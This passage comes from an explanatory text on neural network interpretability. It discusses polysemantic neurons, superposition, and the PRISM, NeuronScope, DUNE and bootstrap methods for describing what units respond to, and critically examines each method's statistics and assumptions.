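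Their definition of a concept also makes the second reading harder to reject. A concept is a reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, and it need not have a natural description in human language. So neuron 221 may respond to a single concept even if nobody can find a word for what songs, dates and handled objects have in common. The lack of a word isn't evidence for a hidden concept either, since any three topics could share a property that nobody can name. To test for one, a researcher could train a separate model to predict the neuron's activation on Quora questions and Wikipedia passages, then try it on novels. If it picked out the sentences about handling objects, that would be some evidence of a common property.

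### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions, and one neuron contributes to several concepts.

In this invented example, a layer with two neurons represents three concepts. The concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

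| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot product with the song direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a song | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opens with a date | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Someone handles an object | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| About a song and opens with a date | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 activates equally for songs and dates, so its top-activating sentences would show both patterns. The song direction separates songs from the other two concepts as long as each text contains only one of the three. When a song and a date occur together, the reading for songs drops from 1 to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best if the concepts rarely occur together.

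A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. For example, two neurons have room to represent two concepts without overlap. But if the concepts' directions are diagonal to the axes, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the second neuron still responds equally to both concepts.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons as a result of which axes one reads. It cites an image classifier in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The paper adds that the non-linear functions inside a network push concepts to line up with neurons to some extent. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) mentions noise during training as another possible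 cause of polysemantic neurons.

### How PRISM describes a unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives every unit five descriptions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from the web collection C4 through the model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Divide the top 1% of these averages into 1,000 equal steps and take one excerpt from each.
2. Turn the 1,000 excerpts into vectors with a separate sentence-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
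3. From each cluster, take the 20 excerpts with the highest averages and mark the tokens where the unit is most active. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes one description of what the excerpts share.

PRISM calculates two scores from the descriptions. One of these, the polysemanticity score, is the average cosine similarity between a unit's five descriptions. Despite its name, a low score means that the unit looks polysemantic, and a high score means that the descriptions all express much the same idea.

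For the description score, Gemini writes ten new texts to fit a description, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the AUC, the measure used earlier for truth probes, so a unit that doesn't respond to the described concept should score about 0.5. This score is more useful than the other for telling the three readings apart because it uses new texts.

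The paper's leading example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which PRISM describes in terms of numbers, personal experiences and indefinite articles. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to one concept. PRISM's descriptions make it look polysemantic, but they don't rule out a single broader concept. Numbers and indefinite articles both come before nouns and indicate how many there are, as in "three weeks" and "a week", and people often use such phrases when recounting their experiences. A fairer test of OpenAI's label would use texts about personal experiences without numbers or indefinite articles.

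### The best of five

The researchers compared PRISM with earlier methods that produce one description per unit. They used about 60 units from each model, 20 from each of three layers. The GPT-2 XL units came from layers 0, 20 and 40, so the unit in layer 47 was not among them.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Earlier single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, feed-forward units | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
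| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward units | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, sparse autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the first column, where PRISM does at least as well as the single description in three of the four cases. But picking the best of five scores raises the result even if the descriptions are useless. In one of the paper's sanity checks, the researchers gave the GPT-2 XL units descriptions that belonged to other units. The mean AUC fell to 0.52, but the best of five still averaged 0.65, which is as good as the earlier single descriptions that GPT-4 had written for the units being tested.

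Most of the 0.13 gap in the sanity check is probably noise. If a unit's activations are unrelated to a description and the ten texts are independent, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five such scores will be about 0.11 above their mean.

PRISM's real descriptions still score higher than the misplaced ones, by 0.20 on the best of five and by 0.13 on the mean, so they contain information about the GPT-2 XL units. When the best description for each unit is left out, the mean of the other four is still higher for real descriptions, at (5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60, than for misplaced ones, at 0.49. These averages don't show how many descriptions work for a given unit. A unit with one excellent description and four useless ones could have the same mean as a unit with five fairly good ones, but only the second would be a candidate for several concepts.

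For the other models, we have little evidence that the average description works. The mean of 0.43 for the Gemma features is even below 0.5, so texts written to fit a description tended to activate the feature less than unrelated texts did.

### Five clusters from any collection

PRISM always finds five clusters because the researchers set the number in advance. They argue that this is harmless for a unit with one concept, since its five descriptions will be similar and the polysemanticity score will reflect that. The descriptions are similar in one of their examples, where nearly all of them mention units of time.

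PRISM may often fail because it clusters whole excerpts by their content, while a unit may respond to just a few tokens in each. A unit that responds only to durations would activate on recipes, match reports and job advertisements. PRISM would probably put these in separate clusters, and the language model might describe them as cooking times, periods of play and years of experience. The researchers observe that the model tends to add context to an obvious concept where a person would name only the concept. Those additions make the descriptions less similar, so the unit looks more polysemantic than it is.

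The clusters may also reflect the variety of text on the web more than the behavior of the unit. The clustering algorithm will sort any 1,000 excerpts from C4 into five groups of similar excerpts. The paper's other sanity check replaces the strongly activating excerpts with random ones, and the AUC falls to 0.68 for the best description and 0.54 for the mean. However, the researchers also shuffled the random excerpts between clusters, so Gemini had to describe groups with nothing in common. To test the objection, they would need to leave the random excerpts in the clusters where the algorithm put them.

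Another experiment in the paper comes close to this by running the whole procedure on excerpts from each quarter of the activation range. Excerpts from the lowest quarter were properly clustered but barely activated the unit, and the mean AUC was only 0.53. The top quarter gave 0.65, the same as the top 1%. Coherent clusters alone are therefore not enough for a good description score, which is a point in PRISM's favour.

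The polysemanticity score doesn't have this protection, because it doesn't use activations. For example, Llama's descriptions were almost as different from each other as random descriptions were, and the researchers take this to mean that Llama's units respond to more diverse concepts. But the descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.52, so it seems at least as likely that most of them are wrong, since five wrong descriptions will usually differ from each other too.

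The human evaluation is too small to settle any of this. One co-author read the five clusters for each of six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions, labelled every cluster and rated how polysemantic the unit seemed. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the automatic scores. For one unit, both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author's labels also included "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini's included recollection and personal experiences. Since both sets of labels describe the same clusters, the agreement supports the labels but can't show that the clusters reflect the unit.

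One improvement is to let the data determine the number of clusters. Gupta and Kumar do this for units in an image classifier, using the 50 image patches that most activate each unit. They try two to five clusters and keep the number that separates the patches best. The method can't return a single cluster, so it relies on a comparison with chance to recognise a unit that has only one concept. They make this comparison by rotating the patches' vectors at random and measuring the clusters again. But a rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so the clusters should come out the same, and the comparison can't show whether they are real.

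Their intervention is more informative. They pasted patches from a unit's clusters into other images, which raised the unit's activation more than pasting random patches did. If this holds for each of a unit's clusters separately, the third reading is much less plausible for that unit.

### Splitting explanations instead of texts

In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate a unit and writes long, deliberately inclusive explanations. It then splits these into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An algorithm clusters the sentences by meaning, without a preset number of clusters, and one sentence represents each cluster.

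In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites each of these sentences for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. Another model uses each candidate to predict the unit's activations, and the candidate whose predictions correlate most strongly with the actual activations is selected.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active units in each of four layers of three language models. Units in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5 concepts, depending on the layer, while those in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5. Frequently active units may have more patterns than others because they respond to more texts.

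The main comparison is between NeuronScope with and without its last stage, rewriting. Rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Both versions have the same number of descriptions per unit, so the improvement is evidence for rewriting but doesn't show whether several descriptions are better than one.

The printed examples give reason to doubt the counts. One unit in Llama received three descriptions:

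- the token "Rolla", a town in Missouri
- names of towns linked to notable institutions or events
- names of any populated places in the world

These three descriptions express one concept at different levels of specificity, since Rolla is a university town and every university town is a populated place. An earlier method described the same unit in a single paragraph about US cities, often mentioned near a university, and listed Rolla among eight examples. A researcher could decide between the three descriptions by comparing the unit's activation on Rolla, on other university towns and on towns without a university.

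Another unit ended up with six descriptions, all about program code. Two involve the symbol "#", and a third involves the start of a comment, which "#" often marks. The first of the original explanations was that the unit responds to words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six includes this. In this example, the procedure kept several versions of one idea and lost the explanation that differed most from the rest.

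### Separating concepts by their source in the network

PRISM and NeuronScope both use the meaning of texts or descriptions to judge whether two patterns belong together. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) instead look at how the activation arises inside the network. Their idea is that if a unit responds to dogs and violins for unrelated reasons, different units in the layer below should be responsible for the two responses.

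Before any non-linear function, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of the activations q in the layer below, plus a constant b:

a = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b

The terms w₁q₁, w₂q₂ and so on show how much each lower unit contributes. DUNE collects these contributions for each of the image regions that most activate the unit and scales each region's set to the same length. It then groups the sets with a clustering algorithm that infers the number of groups from the data. It replaces the unit with one subunit per group and divides the weights between them. If a lower unit contributes much more in one group than in the others, its weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

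Suppose, for example, that a unit has the weights (1, 1, 0.5) and b = 0, and that two groups emerge.

| Image | Activations below | Original unit | Dog subunit, weights (1, 0, 0.25) | Violin subunit, weights (0, 1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Violin | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The two images produce the same activation in the original unit but different activations in the subunits. The subunits' activations always add up to the original unit's, so the rest of the network receives exactly what it did before. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the activations it re-expresses.

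The main tests used DINOv2, an image model. Bağcı and colleagues measured how similar a unit's 100 most activating images were in the model's own representation. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.85 for the subunits. They also chose one concept for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new images, including weak activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.105 to 0.341. Both results were better than those of every sparse autoencoder tested, and the model's accuracy at classifying images stayed at 84.3%. Repeated runs on the same data produced subunits that were about 92% similar on average.

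The second measure is especially relevant because it covers more than the top of the activation range. It suggests the subunits are closer to single concepts than the original units were, which fits the first reading. But a correlation of 0.341 is modest, so one concept leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained.

DUNE's assumption also holds more reliably in one direction than in the other. Two unrelated concepts will probably reach a unit through different lower units, but so may two parts of a single concept. A unit for dogs might receive one input from a detector for muzzles and another from a detector for paws, and DUNE could split it into two subunits even though "dog" describes it well. The number of subunits is also partly a choice. The main results are for a representation eight times the size of the original, or about eight subunits per unit, but the paper illustrates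 one unit with two subunits and another with four.

Questions about songs and passages with dates both activate neuron 221. If they did so through the same units in the layer below, a common concept would be more plausible. DUNE would need some adaptation to test this, because BERT normalises the output of each layer, so the neuron's activation isn't a simple weighted sum.

### Several candidates for one concept

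A method can also return several concepts because it isn't sure which one is right. Yan and colleagues want to know how far the best match in their set of candidate concepts depends on the particular inputs in the probing dataset. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works like this:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset at random, with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
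2. Find the best concept for the neuron on the new dataset.
3. Repeat this K times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set S until they account for at least t of the K runs.

Suppose K = 100, t = 95, and "guitar" wins 60 runs, "music" 30, "concert" 8 and "stage" 2. "Guitar" and "music" together cover only 90 runs, so S also includes "concert".

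The method comes with a guarantee that S probably contains the right concept, c*, under two assumptions. The candidates must include c*, and c* must be more similar to the neuron than every other candidate by at least some margin Δ. If k runs chose a concept in S, the theorem states that

P(c* is in S) ≥ Σ (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1

Here p is a limit on the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept, and the sum is the probability that fewer than K − k of K independent runs do so. With K = 100 and k = 95, the sum is 95% if p is 2%, but 44% if p is 5%.

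The last line of the paper's proof swaps p and 1 − p, but a short argument gives a stronger result. S can miss c* only if all 95 runs that chose a concept in S were wrong, which is practically impossible for independent runs with p = 5%.

How small p is depends on the margin. If similarity means the share of inputs on which neuron and concept match, the paper's formulas give

p = 2 × (number of candidates) × e^(−nΔ²/2)

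where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs, a margin of 0.05 makes p about 0.7%. At 0.04, p is already 67%, and at 0.03 the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing.

The runs aren't independent, however, because all K datasets are resampled from the same original one, while the value of p applies to a fresh sample from the whole population of inputs. If the original dataset is unrepresentative, the same error can appear in every run. Resampling the Quora questions might return "songs" for neuron 221 in nearly every run, and resampling the Wikipedia passages might return "opens with a date" just as reliably. Each answer would look stable because resampling one dataset never adds sentences from the other.

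The concepts found also depend on the search method. Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to two existing methods on the same image network. One was more stable and returned mostly concrete concepts, while the other returned more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

The guarantee assumes one right answer, so S contains candidates for that answer rather than a list of the things the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to two concepts can even get a smaller set than a neuron that responds to one. For example, a neuron might activate on 1,000 texts, made up of all 600 texts about songs in the dataset and all 400 that open with a date. If similarity is the overlap measure used earlier for the pet descriptions, "songs" scores 0.6 and "dates" scores 0.4. "Songs" will win practically every run, and S will contain only "songs". A second neuron might activate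 only on texts about songs, but with both "songs" and "music" among the candidates. These two fit almost the same texts, so each wins some of the runs and S contains both.

The second neuron's set contains several concepts only because of uncertainty, so more data would eventually reduce it to one. More data would never add "dates" to the first neuron's set, though. To find that concept, a researcher could delete every text about songs and run the search again. The first neuron would still activate on 400 texts, all of which "dates" would now match perfectly, while the second neuron would have no activations left to explain.
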